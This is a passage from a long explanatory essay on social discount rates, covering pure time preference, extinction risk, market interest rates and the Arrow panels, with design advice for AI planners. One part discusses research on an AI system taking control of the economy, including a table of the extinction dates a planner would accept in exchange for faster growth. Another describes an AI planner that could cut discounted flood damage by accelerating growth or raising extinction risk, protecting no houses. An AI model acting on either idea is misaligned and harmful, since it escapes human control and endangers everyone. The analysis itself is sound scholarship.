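Most people think parents may put their own children before strangers. Arrow argued in 1999 that a positive δ expresses the same permissible partiality, extended over time. Greaves reports that Cowen and Parfit, among others, reply that future wellbeing can be just as valuable as present wellbeing without anyone being obliged to maximise the total. A parent can accept that a stranger's child matters equally and still pay for her own child's education.

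Arrow's defenders can respond that the formula is meant to identify what a generation is best advised to do, within the limits of morality, not to measure value. Mintz-Woo attributes a related view to Kelleher, who warns that it may be "highly misleading" to assume that a positive δ penalises people simply for living later. It could instead limit how much morality demands of people now. Critics would rather keep an impartial measure of value and state such limits separately.

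Stating partiality separately has an advantage, because partiality doesn't justify a constant yearly rate. People may feel closer to their grandchildren than to people living 200 years from now, but hardly any closer to those people than to people living 300 years from now. Yet a δ of 1.5% gives wellbeing in 200 years more than four times the weight of wellbeing in 300 years (5.1% versus 1.1%).

Arrow's proposal fits the intuition better. As Dasgupta describes it, each generation gives extra weight to its own wellbeing and treats all later generations alike. But this makes plans unstable. Suppose each generation gives all later ones half weight, and a policy would lower generation 2's wellbeing by 10 units and raise generation 3's by 15. Generation 1 approves, because it counts a loss of 5 and a gain of 7.5. When generation 2's turn comes, it counts a loss of 10 and a gain of 7.5, so it cancels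 the policy, as generation 1 could have foreseen. This reversal is worse than Ben's regret about the doughnuts, because it undoes a plan that is still under way. A constant δ avoids the problem, but then the weights no longer match the partiality that was supposed to justify them.

Dasgupta rejects the comparison with private life altogether. Personal ties may guide a parent's decisions, but they should not influence a public official's climate policy. The same distinction would apply to AI systems. A system that helps a woman plan her estate may favour her children, but one that helps a government plan flood defences acts for the public.

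### Endless futures

Some economists defend a positive δ on formal grounds. Without discounting, the total wellbeing of an endless series of generations can be infinite, as can an agent's total reward. A world in which every generation gets 2 units of wellbeing then has the same total as one in which every generation gets 1.

The difficulty remains even if we don't add up wellbeing. Suppose an endless future has odd-numbered generations with a wellbeing of 1 and even-numbered ones with 0. Raising generation 2 from 0 to 1 benefits someone and harms nobody, so the new future is better by the Pareto principle. But both futures contain infinitely many 1s and infinitely many 0s, so we can turn either into the other by rearranging the generations. If the order of generations doesn't matter, the two futures must be equally good. Complete indifference to order therefore contradicts the Pareto principle.

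A weaker kind of impartiality, which allows only finitely many generations to change places, avoids this contradiction but leads to others. According to Dasgupta's summary, Tjalling Koopmans found that a ranking must be impatient if it is continuous and always prefers more wellbeing for some generations and less for none. Continuous means roughly that tiny changes in wellbeing never make the ranking jump. Lars-Gunnar Svensson showed that a complete ranking can treat generations impartially if it does not have to be continuous, and he saw little reason to insist on continuity.

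Another reply is that humanity won't last forever, so we shouldn't base actual decisions on puzzles about infinity. Greaves finds a reply by Dasgupta more powerful for practical purposes. The theorems require δ to be above zero, but any positive value satisfies them, even 10⁻¹⁰⁰ per cent a year, as she notes. A δ of 0.0001% would still leave wellbeing in a century with 99.99% of its weight. The theorems therefore don't support a δ of 1% or 2%. Similarly, the need for a finite total doesn't justify a γ of 0.99 in a learning agent, because 0.999999 would also make the total finite.

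With a δ that small, half the discounted total would come from more than 690,000 years ahead if wellbeing stayed constant. The total would then depend almost entirely on whether people survive.

### Extinction risk

Supporters of a zero δ value later lives equally, but they generally accept one reason for discounting future wellbeing, which is that later people may never exist. Let h be the chance of human extinction in any one year. If h is constant, humanity survives t years with probability (1 − h)^t. Multiplying future wellbeing by this probability has the same effect as a δ of h/(1 − h), which is almost exactly h when h is small. Stern's δ of 0.1% was an allowance of this kind, and it implies roughly a 10% chance of extinction per century.

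Mintz-Woo argues that Stern's reasoning should cover every outside event that could stop a policy from delivering its benefits, and so should produce a higher rate. But different policies can fail for different reasons. An earthquake might destroy a sea wall without affecting a vaccination programme, so adding the same allowance to δ for every policy would misjudge the risk to at least some. Each policy's forecast should instead include its own probability of failure.

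The risk of individual death is a good reason for a person to discount her own future, but a bad reason for society to discount the future. Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Paradox of Doom*, compare a selfish person with a social planner. Suppose the yearly extinction risk h is 0.1% and a person's own yearly risk of death is 1.25%, which corresponds to a life of about 80 years. She would discount her future by about 1.4% a year. But if the population stays constant, a birth replaces each death, and the planner discounts by only 0.1%. If the population grows, the planner's rate also depends on population ethics. With growth of 0.5% a year, a planner who adds up everyone's wellbeing would give later years slightly more weight than earlier ones, while a planner who cares about average wellbeing would not.

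#### When the decision changes the risk

Growiec and Prettner argue that a greater danger of extinction weakens the incentive to prevent it. If people raise their estimate of h from 0.1% to 1%, the weight of wellbeing 50 years from now falls from 95% to 61%. They then have less reason to pay for long-term projects, which Growiec and Prettner say include preventing extinction.

The argument treats h as fixed, which is exactly what a prevention project tries to change. Suppose wellbeing stays at u a year for as long as humanity survives, and there is no other discounting. The expected total is

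u + (1 − h)u + (1 − h)²u + … = u/h

With h at 1%, this equals 100u. A safety programme that permanently lowers h to 0.9% raises the value to about 111u, a gain equal to 11 years of everyone's present wellbeing. An analyst who had entered the 1% as δ and left it unchanged would see no gain.

Growiec and Prettner make an exception for interventions that people believe will lower the risk. This exception covers any serious attempt to prevent extinction, so the paradox is much narrower than it first appears. It applies best to temporary protection. Removing a 1% chance of extinction this year is worth about 10u if h is 0.1% afterwards, but only 1u if h is 1%, because the people saved remain in danger.

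*The Economics of p(doom)*, a later paper by Growiec and Prettner (2026), separates time preference from survival by multiplying future wellbeing by one factor for δ and another for the probability that humanity has survived. It also discusses a formula from Leopold Aschenbrenner and Philip Trammell in which h rises with consumption and falls with spending on safety. Growiec and Prettner warn that if an AI system took control of the economy with fixed values that ignore this link, it might pursue growth and spend nothing on safety, which would make eventual extinction certain.

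They then ask when a benevolent planner would accept such a takeover in exchange for faster growth. In the cases below, growth rises from 1.75% to 30% a year, but humanity is certain to go extinct at a known date. The table gives the earliest extinction date the planner would accept, in years after the takeover.

| δ | η = 1 | η = 1.5 | η = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 267 | 3,567 | 6,551 |
| 1% | 85 | 613 | 1,186 |
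| 3% | 42 | 196 | 379 |
| 5% | 30 | 118 | 225 |

With a δ of zero, no date would be late enough, since an endless future would always be worth more than a finite one. The choice of η matters about as much as the choice of δ, and even more when the danger is immediate. If the takeover brings either instant extinction or permanent abundance, a planner with a δ of 3% accepts a 45% chance of extinction when η is 1, but only about 0.28% when η is 1.5.

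A more patient planner can accept a higher risk of extinction. With η at 1, lowering δ from 5% to 1% raises the acceptable chance of immediate extinction from 34% to 69%, because the planner cares more about the long period of abundance that might follow. With η at 1.5, the same change slightly lowers the acceptable chance.

These numbers also depend on how well off people are to begin with, which partly explains the very low tolerance for risk. Growiec and Prettner's results imply that people start with about 47,000 times the consumption they need to subsist. When η is above 1, wellbeing has a ceiling, and at η = 1.5 these people have already reached 99.5% of it, so growth can add almost nothing. If they started at 50 times subsistence, the same formulas would give an acceptable chance of about 9% instead of 0.28%, and an acceptable extinction date of about 82 years instead of 196.

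### Time, wealth and risk in an AI objective

For an AI system that ranks long-term public policies, these arguments favour an objective with three separate parts: a weight for time, a function that converts consumption into wellbeing, and a probability of survival that depends on the chosen policy. If a designer combines them in a single γ that includes a 1% extinction risk, policies that reduce that risk get no credit for doing so. In a simulation that already stops when humanity dies out, lowering γ for extinction risk would count that risk twice.

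Once policies can affect survival, the designer also has to decide how good a life is compared with no life at all. Economists often write wellbeing as

U(c) = c^(1−η)/(1 − η)

When η is 2, U equals −1/c, which is negative at every level of consumption. This doesn't matter in ordinary discounting, because adding a constant to U doesn't change the ranking of policies. But if the designer scores extinction as zero, the system will rank extinction above every future in which people survive. Growiec and Prettner avoid this by shifting the function so that wellbeing is zero at subsistence and positive above it. Neither δ nor η can determine where that zero should be.

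Ethical argument doesn't supply exact values for the other parts either. In *Choosing the Future*, Millner and Heal (2021) regard the parameters as basic value judgements on which people may never agree. Mintz-Woo thinks knowledge of moral theory won't help anyone pick particular numbers, even if the choice is a moral one. For public decisions, there is a strong case for a δ close to zero, apart from extinction risk. But the tests of η give values from about 1 to 4. At 2% growth, r could therefore be from 2% to 8%, and $1 million in a century could be worth $138,000 today or less than $500. A designer can run the system across that range and see which policies keep their rank. Where the ranking changes, a single recommendation would hide a choice about inequality that someone still has to make.

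## Market evidence: interest rates and returns on investment

Market rates seem to offer a way to narrow the wide range of discount rates that ethical argument leaves, because they reflect choices people make with their own money. The main argument for using them is that money spent on one investment is no longer available for another, which is true whether or not anyone is impatient.

### The opportunity-cost argument

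Suppose a city can spend $100 million on a sea wall that will prevent $269 million of flood damage in 50 years, a return of 2% a year. If capital elsewhere earns 5% a year, the same money in a fund would grow to $1,147 million, enough for people in 50 years to repair all the damage and have $878 million left over. Even someone who cares equally about every generation should then prefer the fund, so a descriptivist can demand a 5% return without caring less about later people.

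The argument assumes that somebody sets up the fund. If the city cancels the wall and cuts taxes instead, residents will spend part of the money on themselves. They would have to invest just under a quarter of it to match the wall's benefits, and they and their heirs would have to leave it untouched for 50 years. Even if they invested all of it, spending 2.9% of the fund each year would cut its growth to 2% and cancel the advantage. The heirs may also not be the people the wall would have protected.

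In *The Choice of Discount Rate for Climate Change Policy Evaluation*, Goulder and Williams (2012) argue that whether a government should adopt a climate policy with a below-market return depends on the alternatives it actually has. If its only alternative is to do nothing, the policy is worth adopting as long as it raises social welfare. If the government can instead pass the same sum to future generations by adding to the capital stock, for example by cutting its deficit, that would be better.

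The comparison also depends on relative prices, since Goulder and Williams note that environmental goods may become more valuable relative to manufactured ones. If the value of what the wall protects rises by 3% a year relative to other goods, the wall's true return is about 5%, and the fund has no advantage. They would include this increase in the estimate of benefits without changing the discount rate.

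An AI planner with a 5% hurdle rate would reject the wall even if no one planned to set up the fund. Its designer can avoid this by having the planner compare the wall with what the city would actually do with the money otherwise.

### Which market rate?

Suppose the alternative investment is real. The planner still has to decide which return to use, and the candidates differ enormously over a century.

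| Evidence | Yearly rate | Present value of $1 million in a century |
|---|---|---|
| Safe US government debt, official average | 3% | $52,000 |
| Risky US capital such as shares, official average | 7% | $1,150 |
| Housing, average return | 6% | $2,900 |
| Housing, claims 100 years away | below 2.6% | more than $77,000 |
| US interest-rate history, adjusted for uncertainty | 2% | $138,000 |

#### Safe and risky returns

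The first two rates come from official US guidance, as Millner and Heal report. The gap between them is largely a reward for risk. Shares tend to do badly when the economy does, which is when people most need the money, so investors demand a higher average return. A public project should carry a premium for its own risk, not for the risk of shares. Millner and Heal give a standard formula for this:

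rate = risk-free rate + β × η × σ²

Here σ² is the variance of consumption growth, and β measures how closely the project's payoffs follow that growth. If the project pays most when the economy does badly, as insurance does, β is negative and the project's discount rate is below the risk-free rate.

The formula describes actual markets poorly. With η at 2 and a standard deviation of 2% for consumption growth, a β of 1 adds only 0.08 percentage points to the discount rate. A β of 5 adds 0.4 points, whereas the official rates are four points apart. An analyst who uses 7% is therefore including something in the rate that the usual model of preferences doesn't explain.

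Goulder and Williams prefer to adjust the benefits for risk and then discount them at a risk-free rate. They point out that uncertainty about a benefit has the same effect whether the benefit arrives today or in a century. A risk premium in the discount rate, however, compounds over time. Raising the rate from 3% to 7% cuts the value of a payoff in 100 years by a factor of 45, however risky that payoff is.

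#### Very long leases

Most financial assets provide little evidence about how people discount the distant future, but some housing contracts last for centuries. In Britain and Singapore, people can buy a freehold, which lasts forever, or a leasehold, which ends on a fixed date, when the home returns to the freeholder. In *Very Long-Run Discount Rates*, Giglio, Maggiori and Stroebel (2015) compared the prices of freeholds with those of leaseholds lasting 99 to 999 years. They used data on all residential sales in the United Kingdom from 2004 to 2013 and in Singapore from 1995 to 2013, and allowed for differences in location and building.

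Giglio and colleagues found that a 100-year leasehold sold for over 10% less than an otherwise identical freehold. The difference is what buyers pay today for rents that begin in a century. If rents never changed, a 10% difference would imply a discount rate of 2.3%. The implied rate would be higher if rents grew and lower if the difference were larger. The researchers conclude that the rate for 100-year claims is below 2.6%. At housing's average return of 6%, and with constant rents, rents after the first century would make up only 0.3% of a freehold's value, so the two kinds of home would sell for nearly the same price.

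Rents are risky, so the study implies a risk-free rate of at most 2.6% for such distant claims. But the buyers are all alive now, and a buyer who plans to sell in ten years may care only about what the next buyer will pay. The estimate also comes from proprietary data. Silva and Szumilo consider this a major drawback and repeat the British analysis with public records in *Rates of discount past*, which makes their replication a useful check on the 2.6% figure.

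#### Uncertain future rates

Nobody knows what capital will earn in 2100, and that uncertainty lowers the rate an analyst should apply to distant payoffs. Suppose the rate will be either 1% or 7% for the next century, with equal probability. A payoff of $1 million in 100 years is then worth either $370,000 or $1,150 today. The average is about $185,000, which corresponds to a single rate of 1.7%, well below the 4% average of the two rates. The 7% case hardly affects the result because it makes the payoff almost worthless.

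Goulder and Williams report an estimate of this effect by Richard Newell and William Pizer, who used two centuries of US interest rates. Their certainty-equivalent rate starts at 4% and falls to 2% after 100 years, 1% after 200 and 0.5% after 300. Using these falling rates roughly doubles the expected benefits of climate policy. The result depends on interest rates having no tendency to return to a normal level, and the simple averaging is valid only if the benefits don't depend on the interest rate.

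### One rate for welfare, another for compensation

Most of these estimates are meant to measure the return on capital. Goulder and Williams argue that economists use "the discount rate" for two different things, and that this return is only one of them. Their *social-welfare-equivalent* rate comes from the Ramsey formula, with δ and η taken from a chosen welfare function. A planner uses it to judge whether a policy makes the generations as a whole better off, as measured by that function. Their *finance-equivalent* rate is the return on additional capital. A planner needs it to test, as in Nordhaus's borrowing example, whether the winners could compensate the losers and still be better off.

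The two can lead to different conclusions about the sea wall. At Stern's rate of 1.4%, the $269 million of avoided damage is worth $134 million now, so the $100 million wall raises welfare. At a 5% return on capital, it is worth only $23 million, so the wall fails the compensation test. To compensate present people, the government could let them consume $23 million that they would otherwise have invested. That would cost people in 50 years $269 million, the wall's entire benefit, and present people would still be $77 million worse off.

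Goulder and Williams conclude that both rates can guide policy. Anyone who uses the finance rate to reject the wall relies on the moral appeal of possible compensation. A planner who uses the welfare rate can still accept everything Nordhaus says about returns on capital.

The distinction resolves part of the dispute, but the city still has to decide whether to build the wall when the two tests disagree. Goulder and Williams consider the welfare test more complete and the compensation test less subjective, and they don't rank one above the other. The compensation test is weakest when no compensation will be paid, and Millner and Heal say that the required transfers are almost always infeasible in practice. The welfare test's weakness is that it brings back every disagreement about δ and η.

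In principle, a government could remove the conflict by raising society's saving. If people consume less now and invest more, consumption grows faster, which raises the welfare rate. The extra capital also earns a lower return, which reduces the finance rate. At the best level of saving, the two rates are equal, somewhere between 1.4% and 5% in the example, and both tests give the same answer. A finance rate above the welfare rate is a sign that the economy is saving too little by the standards of the chosen welfare function.

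Models such as DICE obscure the difference between descriptive and prescriptive discount rates because they use one function both to predict how people save and to judge the result. Goulder and Williams recommend using two functions. A designer can build an AI planner the same way, using market data to predict behavior and a separate welfare function to rank the predicted outcomes.

### Objections to market rates and the replies

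#### Future people do not trade

Millner and Heal show that market rates don't give enough weight to people not yet born, who cannot trade bonds today, even if markets are perfect and altruism between generations is genuine. Defenders of market rates can argue that prices already reflect later generations' interests, because parents care about their children, who will care about theirs. But a planner who also gives unborn people any direct weight will be more patient than the market. Suppose each generation gives its children's wellbeing half the weight of its own. Market prices then give the second generation 50% of the first generation's weight. If a planner also counts the second generation's own preferences, at a fifth of the weight of the first's, the total rises to 70%.

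A similar problem arises within a single life. A woman may wish at 60 that she had spent less at 30, but that wish affects no price because she can't change the past. Millner and Heal cite Andrew Caplin and John Leahy, who found that under plausible conditions, market behaviour is the most impatient of the efficient compromises between a person's earlier and later selves.

#### Wealth determines influence

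Someone with $10 million to lend affects interest rates more than someone with $1,000. If wealth moved from people who save a lot to people who save little, the market rate could rise even if nobody changed their mind about the future.

The compensation test has the same bias because it adds up dollars. A project that gives $100 to a person who lives on $100,000 a year and takes $60 from a person who lives on $10,000 passes by $40. With η at 1, the welfare loss is six times the gain. Descriptivists reply that taxes and benefits are the right tools for dealing with inequality, and that a project should be judged only on whether it increases the total. This is reasonable where a government can tax the winners and pay the losers, but such transfers are harder to arrange between people who live a century apart.

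#### Few assets last long enough

Millner and Heal note that the longest government bonds typically run for 30 years. Longer bonds would not solve the problem, since even the most stable country might default over a century. Descriptivists can extrapolate from past interest rates or use the housing data, but the first method needs a statistical model and the second measures only one risky asset. In *Social Discounting and the Long Rate of Interest*, Brody and Hughston (2018) suggest that for periods longer than financial markets cover, the discount depends on how society weighs long-term benefits against short-term ones. On that view, choosing a discount rate becomes an ethical question again at roughly the point where the rate begins to matter most, because there is no market evidence for periods that long.

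#### Prices contain mistakes

Market prices depend on both what traders believe and what they want. Millner and Heal cite a study of American farmland in which prices responded more strongly to forecasts of climate change in counties where more people believed that global warming was happening. A planner can respect buyers' tastes without adopting their beliefs about the climate, but the price reflects a combination of both.

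Prices also leave out damage that nobody pays for, a point raised in the earlier dispute over DICE. Millner and Heal add a further difficulty. Suppose capital earns 5%, but the right tax on the emissions it causes would take a fifth of its output. The return after the tax would be 4%, at least before the economy adjusted. Nobody can calculate the tax from the 5% return, because the tax depends on how much weight society gives to future damage. The planner therefore has to choose that weight before finding the market rate that was meant to determine it. If the government can't introduce the tax at all, though, 5% remains the correct return for judging small projects.

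#### Moving money through the market

Descriptivists have a general reply to these objections. A planner with any ethical view should want the project with the highest market value, because she can then borrow or lend to move the proceeds to whichever generation she wants to help. If the fund is worth more than the wall, she can choose the fund and give all the proceeds to people in 2076.

Millner and Heal accept the logic but point out that a planner who followed it fully would rearrange consumption across the whole economy and so change the prices she was using. They then consider a planner who can make only small transfers. For her, a positive market value is enough to justify a project, but a project with a negative market value may still be worthwhile. If the market rate is 5%, a project's passing at that rate is therefore stronger evidence for it than failing would be against it.

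### How AI could change interest rates

All these estimates assume that the planner is too small to affect the rate, which might not be true of advanced AI. With Stern's δ and η, r is 2.1% at 2% growth and 10.1% if AI raises growth to 10%. A system instructed to discount at the market rate might then be using a rate that its own actions had changed.

Suppose such a system has to minimise the present value of flood damage. A $1 million flood in 30 years counts as $536,000 at a discount rate of 2.1% but only $56,000 at 10.1%. By speeding up growth, the system could cut the present value of the damage by nine-tenths without protecting any houses. Part of that reduction is justified, since much richer people can bear the loss more easily. But extinction risk also raises r. Growth of 2% combined with a yearly extinction risk of about 7.4% also gives a rate of roughly 10%, so the system would improve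 its score by making extinction more likely.

#### The prediction of higher rates

Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, apply the same reasoning to financial markets. They define transformative AI as technology that changes human life at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. In their favourable case it raises world growth above 30% a year, and in their unfavourable case it causes human extinction. People who expect to be much richer or to die soon have less reason to save, so either belief should push up real (after-inflation) interest rates. With δ at 1% and η at 1, growth of 1% gives a real rate of 2%, close to the level in advanced economies when they wrote, and growth of 30% gives 31%.

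Chow and colleagues tested the link between growth and interest rates using government bonds whose payments rise with inflation. In the United States, Britain, Australia and Canada, higher real rates preceded higher economic growth over the following 10 to 20 years. The oldest of these series begins in 1985, so many of the 20-year periods overlap, and they acknowledge that the observations aren't independent. They also found that rates rose with growth forecasts in survey data covering 89 countries.

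In an earlier post, Chow and colleagues observed that real interest rates for 30 to 50 years ahead were low. They suggested that either transformative AI was unlikely within that period or markets were badly underestimating how soon it would come. A designer who takes the discount rate from the market faces the same two possibilities. If traders are wrong about AI, the planner's discount rate will reflect their mistake, regardless of the planner's own forecasts.

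The prediction has exceptions, several of which Chow and colleagues set out themselves. Uncertainty makes people save as a precaution, which lowers the rate. If growth is lognormally distributed,

r = δ + ηg − ½η² × (variance of growth)

With η at 2, an increase in expected growth from 2% to 5% would normally raise r by six percentage points. If the standard deviation of growth also rose from near zero to about 17 percentage points, the two effects would cancel. Rates might also stay low if AI created new goods that kept extra consumption valuable, or if people cared only about their consumption relative to others'. The ηg term assumes that growth reduces the value of an extra dollar, which would not happen in either case. The Marginal Revolution post *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects along similar lines that "economic growth" isn't one thing.

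#### Models that give opposite answers

The effect also depends on who would own the AI systems. Maresca (2025), in *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations*, assumes that AI will take over workers' labour and that households will control this AI labour in proportion to their wealth when it arrives. Households therefore compete for wealth to gain a larger share of the AI labour, as well as to earn the ordinary return. In the baseline scenarios, one-year interest rates rise to 10–16%, compared with about 3% without this competition. The return on productive capital is lower than the interest rate, because households accept a lower return in exchange for a larger share of the future AI labour. The interest rate therefore differs from the opportunity cost of capital, though descriptivists often treat the two as interchangeable.

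A later paper by Maresca reaches the opposite conclusion about interest rates. According to the abstract in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), growth rises from 2% to 11% in the baseline, but the risk-free rate falls to near zero and the extra return on shares rises from 6% to over 20%. A planner told to use "the market rate" in that economy could value $1 million in 30 years at almost the full amount using the risk-free rate, or at about $4,200 using a 20% return on shares. The Ramsey formula with Stern's parameters would give a third rate, 11.1%.

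#### Bond yields after AI releases

*Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025; revised July 2026) tests for these effects in bond yields around 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model. Long-term yields on US government bonds fell around these dates, by more than 0.1 percentage points on average at some maturities, and stayed lower for about six weeks. Yields on inflation-linked bonds fell as well.

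Andrews and Farboodi tested whether the fall could be chance by repeating the calculation 5,000 times with random dates from the same years. From 15 trading days before a release to 15 after it, the fall was larger than chance would readily explain (p = 0.039 after correcting for the number of bonds tested). The evidence was weaker with a window of 30 days on each side (p = 0.13). They then divided the releases by whether forecasters on the website Metaculus moved their expected date for general AI earlier or later after each one. The fall was concentrated in the 17 releases after which the date moved earlier.

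This fall is the opposite of what Chow and colleagues' basic argument predicts for news of faster progress. In a simple model with η at 2, the average fall would mean that investors had lowered their forecast of yearly consumption growth by 0.049 percentage points, or their estimate of the yearly chance of an extreme outcome (a catastrophe or an end to scarcity) by 0.098 points. It would be odd for investors to respond to better AI by expecting slower growth, and Andrews and Farboodi discuss other explanations. AI may shift wealth away from the people whose saving determines the price of safe bonds, as in Maresca's later model. Its gains may go to rich households that save a lot. Or it may improve the government's finances and so make its debt safer. The data can't distinguish between these explanations.

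If a planner discounts at the yield on government bonds, a fall of 0.1 percentage points in that yield raises the present value of a payoff in 30 years by about 3%. Whether this increase is justified depends on why the yield fell. If bondholders now expect to be poorer, that may be a reason to give future consumption more weight. But the yield can also fall because rich households have more money to save or because US debt has become safer, and neither changes what later people are owed.

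#### A rule in place of a fixed rate

Fixing an AI system's discount rate at today's market rate would stop the system from changing it, but would also ignore how rich later people turn out to be. In *A Discounting Rule for the Social Cost of Carbon*, Newell, Pizer and Prest (2022) compare two possible incomes per person in 2200, $150,000 and $5 million, which imply long-run growth of roughly 1% and 3%. A fixed rate gives a dollar of damage the same present value in both cases.

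Newell and colleagues keep the Ramsey formula and estimate δ and η from market evidence. One interest rate can't determine both parameters, so they also use how quickly long-run rates decline with the time horizon. A higher η makes the discount rate respond more strongly to uncertain growth, so the certainty-equivalent rate falls faster. They choose the η that matches the observed decline, then the δ that matches the short-term rate. Starting from a short-term rate of 3%, they obtain an η of 1.53, which makes a dollar worth about 210 times as much to someone with $150,000 as to someone with $5 million.

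With this rule, an AI planner could use a separate discount rate for each growth forecast without going back to bond market data. The rule still relies on a value of η inferred from financial behaviour, and that value has not been tested against historical data at 10% growth.

Even the right discounting rule gives accurate values only for small changes in consumption. Suppose a person consumes $10,000 a year, and an AI system can raise growth from 2% to 10% for 30 years. Consumption in the last year would then be $174,500 instead of $18,100. That year's gain is worth $83,800 today at the 2.1% discount rate implied by the original growth, and $8,700 at the 10.1% rate implied by the faster growth. Neither figure is right, because the value of an extra dollar falls as the person gets richer. Calculated directly from wellbeing, with η at 1 and δ at 0.1%, the gain is worth about $22,000. To compare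 plans this different, the system needs δ and η, because no single market rate would give the correct answer.

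## Expert panels and government rules: the Arrow recommendations

Governments have to appraise roads, vaccines and power stations even though economists still disagree about δ and η, so several have asked panels of economists which discount rate to use. Kenneth Arrow sat on two of the best-known panels.

### What the panels agreed on

The first panel wrote the 1996 IPCC chapter that separated the descriptive from the prescriptive approach. One of its six members was William Cline, who had already argued for aggressive emissions cuts with a near-zero δ. Arrow et al. (1996), in *Intertemporal equity, discounting, and economic efficiency*, treated the Ramsey formula as common to both approaches and described each way of choosing its parameter values, without recommending one over the other. To reconcile the two approaches, economists would have to deal with distorted markets, the difficulty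 of moving money between generations and the long-term value of environmental goods. A Cato Institute article quotes the chapter's reason for not choosing, which is that economists "can make no special claim to professional expertise in questions of ethics". They can, however, work out what an ethical judgement implies.

The second panel began in 2011, when the US Environmental Protection Agency asked a group of economists how to discount effects on future generations. Arrow and twelve co-authors published their answer in Science in 2013 and a longer version in the Review of Environmental Economics and Policy in 2014. Nordhaus co-wrote both papers, as did Geoffrey Heal, who had criticised the use of market returns.

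The thirteen experts asked whether a government should apply the same discount rate to every future year or a lower rate to distant years, a narrower question than the one the Stern Review had raised. All of them found the arguments for a declining rate compelling and urged US agencies to consider one seriously. They also thought that an agreed procedure for estimating a declining rate would improve on fixed rates that the government rarely updated.

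The panel did not agree on how to set δ and η, which some economists treat as ethical choices for policymakers and others infer from behaviour. It also left open whether to estimate the schedule of discount rates from past interest rates or from uncertainty about economic growth. The thirteen signatories therefore endorsed a rate that declines with the time horizon, but not a particular starting point or steepness.

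### Why uncertainty makes the rate decline

The case for a declining rate does not depend on an ethical premise about later people. In the earlier example, the rate for the whole future is equally likely to be 1% or 7%. The table extends that example from a century to other dates. The certainty-equivalent rate is the single rate that gives the average of the values at 1% and 7%.

| Years until payoff | Value at 1% | Value at 7% | Average | Certainty-equivalent rate |
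|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $990,000 | $935,000 | $962,000 | 3.9% |
| 10 | $905,000 | $508,000 | $707,000 | 3.5% |
| 50 | $608,000 | $34,000 | $321,000 | 2.3% |
| 100 | $370,000 | $1,150 | $185,000 | 1.7% |
| 300 | $51,000 | less than 1 cent | $25,000 | 1.2% |

The two cases contribute almost equally to the average after one year, but after a century the 1% case accounts for 99.7% of it, even though its probability has not changed.

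This works only if the uncertainty persists. Suppose a fresh coin toss each year sets that year's rate at 1% or 7%. The expected discount factor then shrinks by 3.8% every year, so the certainty-equivalent rate stays at 3.9% however distant the payoff. One million dollars in a century is worth about $21,500, compared with $185,000 when a single toss fixes the rate for good. The values differ because high and low rates largely cancel out over a century of yearly tosses, while a single toss gives an even chance of a hundred years at 1%.

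Brody and Hughston extend the calculation from two possible rates to a continuous range. With any finite list of constant rates, the average behaves in the very long run like the lowest rate on the list, a result that the economist Martin Weitzman published in 1998. But if the possible rates follow an exponential distribution with mean L, which includes rates arbitrarily close to zero, the average discount factor after t years is

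1/(1 + Lt)

With L at 4%, $1 million in 200 years is worth about $111,000 today. At a constant 4%, compounded continuously, it would be worth $335. The present value of a distant payoff therefore depends heavily on how much probability an analyst gives to very low rates, and the historical record provides little evidence about those.

Brody and Hughston interpret the distribution as a spread of opinions in a population. The arithmetic is the same for uncertainty about a fact, but the justification for averaging is different. When an analyst averages over possible growth rates, the actual rate will eventually be observed, whereas no future data will show whose δ was right.

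#### When the benefit is uncertain too

The table uses the same payoff in both cases, but climate damage is usually greater in a richer world, which has more property to lose. Newell and colleagues warn that analysts who ignore this link can substantially overstate the social cost of carbon.

Suppose growth over the next century is equally likely to be 1% or 3% a year, δ is zero and η is 1, so the discount rate equals the growth rate. A person consumes $10,000 today, and climate change will cost her successor 1% of consumption in 100 years. That loss is $270 if growth is slow and $1,922 if it is fast. Discounted at the matching rate, each loss is worth $100 today. An analyst who instead multiplies the average loss ($1,096) by the average discount factor (0.211) gets $231. A declining schedule is safe for benefits that don't depend on growth. For other benefits, the analyst has to discount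 each scenario at its own rate before averaging.

### The Weitzman–Gollier puzzle

Christian Gollier, who later served with Weitzman on the 2013 panel, pointed out that averaging seems to give the opposite answer if we compare projects by their future value instead of their present value.

Suppose a project costs $1 million today and is certain to pay $50 million in 100 years, a return of 4% a year. The market rate is equally likely to be 1% or 7%. The average discount factor for the two rates is 0.185, which makes the payoff worth $9.3 million today, so the project looks excellent. But if the $1 million were invested at the market rate instead, it would grow to $2.7 million at 1% or $868 million at 7%. The average is $435 million, far more than $50 million, so by this method the project looks terrible. Averaging present values implies a certainty-equivalent rate of 1.7% over the century,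 while averaging future values implies 6.3%. As the horizon grows, the first rate tends towards the lowest possible market rate and the second towards the highest.

Gollier and Weitzman resolved the puzzle together in 2010. The second method adds up dollars that are worth very different amounts to the people who receive them. If η is 1 and people save sensibly, a century of 7% returns on capital will leave them consuming about 321 times as much as a century of 1% returns would from the same starting wealth, so an extra dollar will be worth about 1/321 as much to them.

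These weights change the comparison. If the rate turns out to be 1%, the project leaves future people $47.3 million better off than the market would have. If it turns out to be 7%, the project leaves them $818 million worse off, but they are so rich that the loss matters only as much as a loss of $2.5 million would in the poorer world, so the project passes. Both methods now require a payoff of at least $5.4 million, which corresponds to a rate of 1.7%.

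At η = 1, the simple average of discount factors is exactly right, because people spend the same amount today whichever rate they face. With a higher η, they would spend more today if they expected 7%, so the project's cost would hurt them less in the case where the project is a poor investment. The certainty-equivalent rate would be lower still. The resolution assumes that people adjust their saving optimally to the rate. If an economy saves too little by the standards of the planner's welfare function, the two methods may not agree exactly.

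### The same procedure with different ethics

An analyst can also derive a declining schedule of discount rates from the Ramsey formula by treating growth as uncertain, and Newell and colleagues give the algebra. The pure rate of time preference stays constant, so the whole decline comes from uncertain growth multiplied by η.

Two economists can therefore accept the panel's recommendation and agree on every forecast, yet disagree about how much to discount the distant future. Suppose both think growth is equally likely to be 1% or 3% permanently.

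| | δ = 2%, η = 1 | δ = 0, η = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Discount rate if growth is 1% | 3% | 2% |
| Discount rate if growth is 3% | 5% | 6% |
| Certainty-equivalent rate over 1 year | 4.0% | 4.0% |
| Certainty-equivalent rate over 100 years | 3.6% | 2.7% |
| $1 million in 100 years | $30,000 | $70,000 |
| $1 million in 300 years | $71 | $1,300 |

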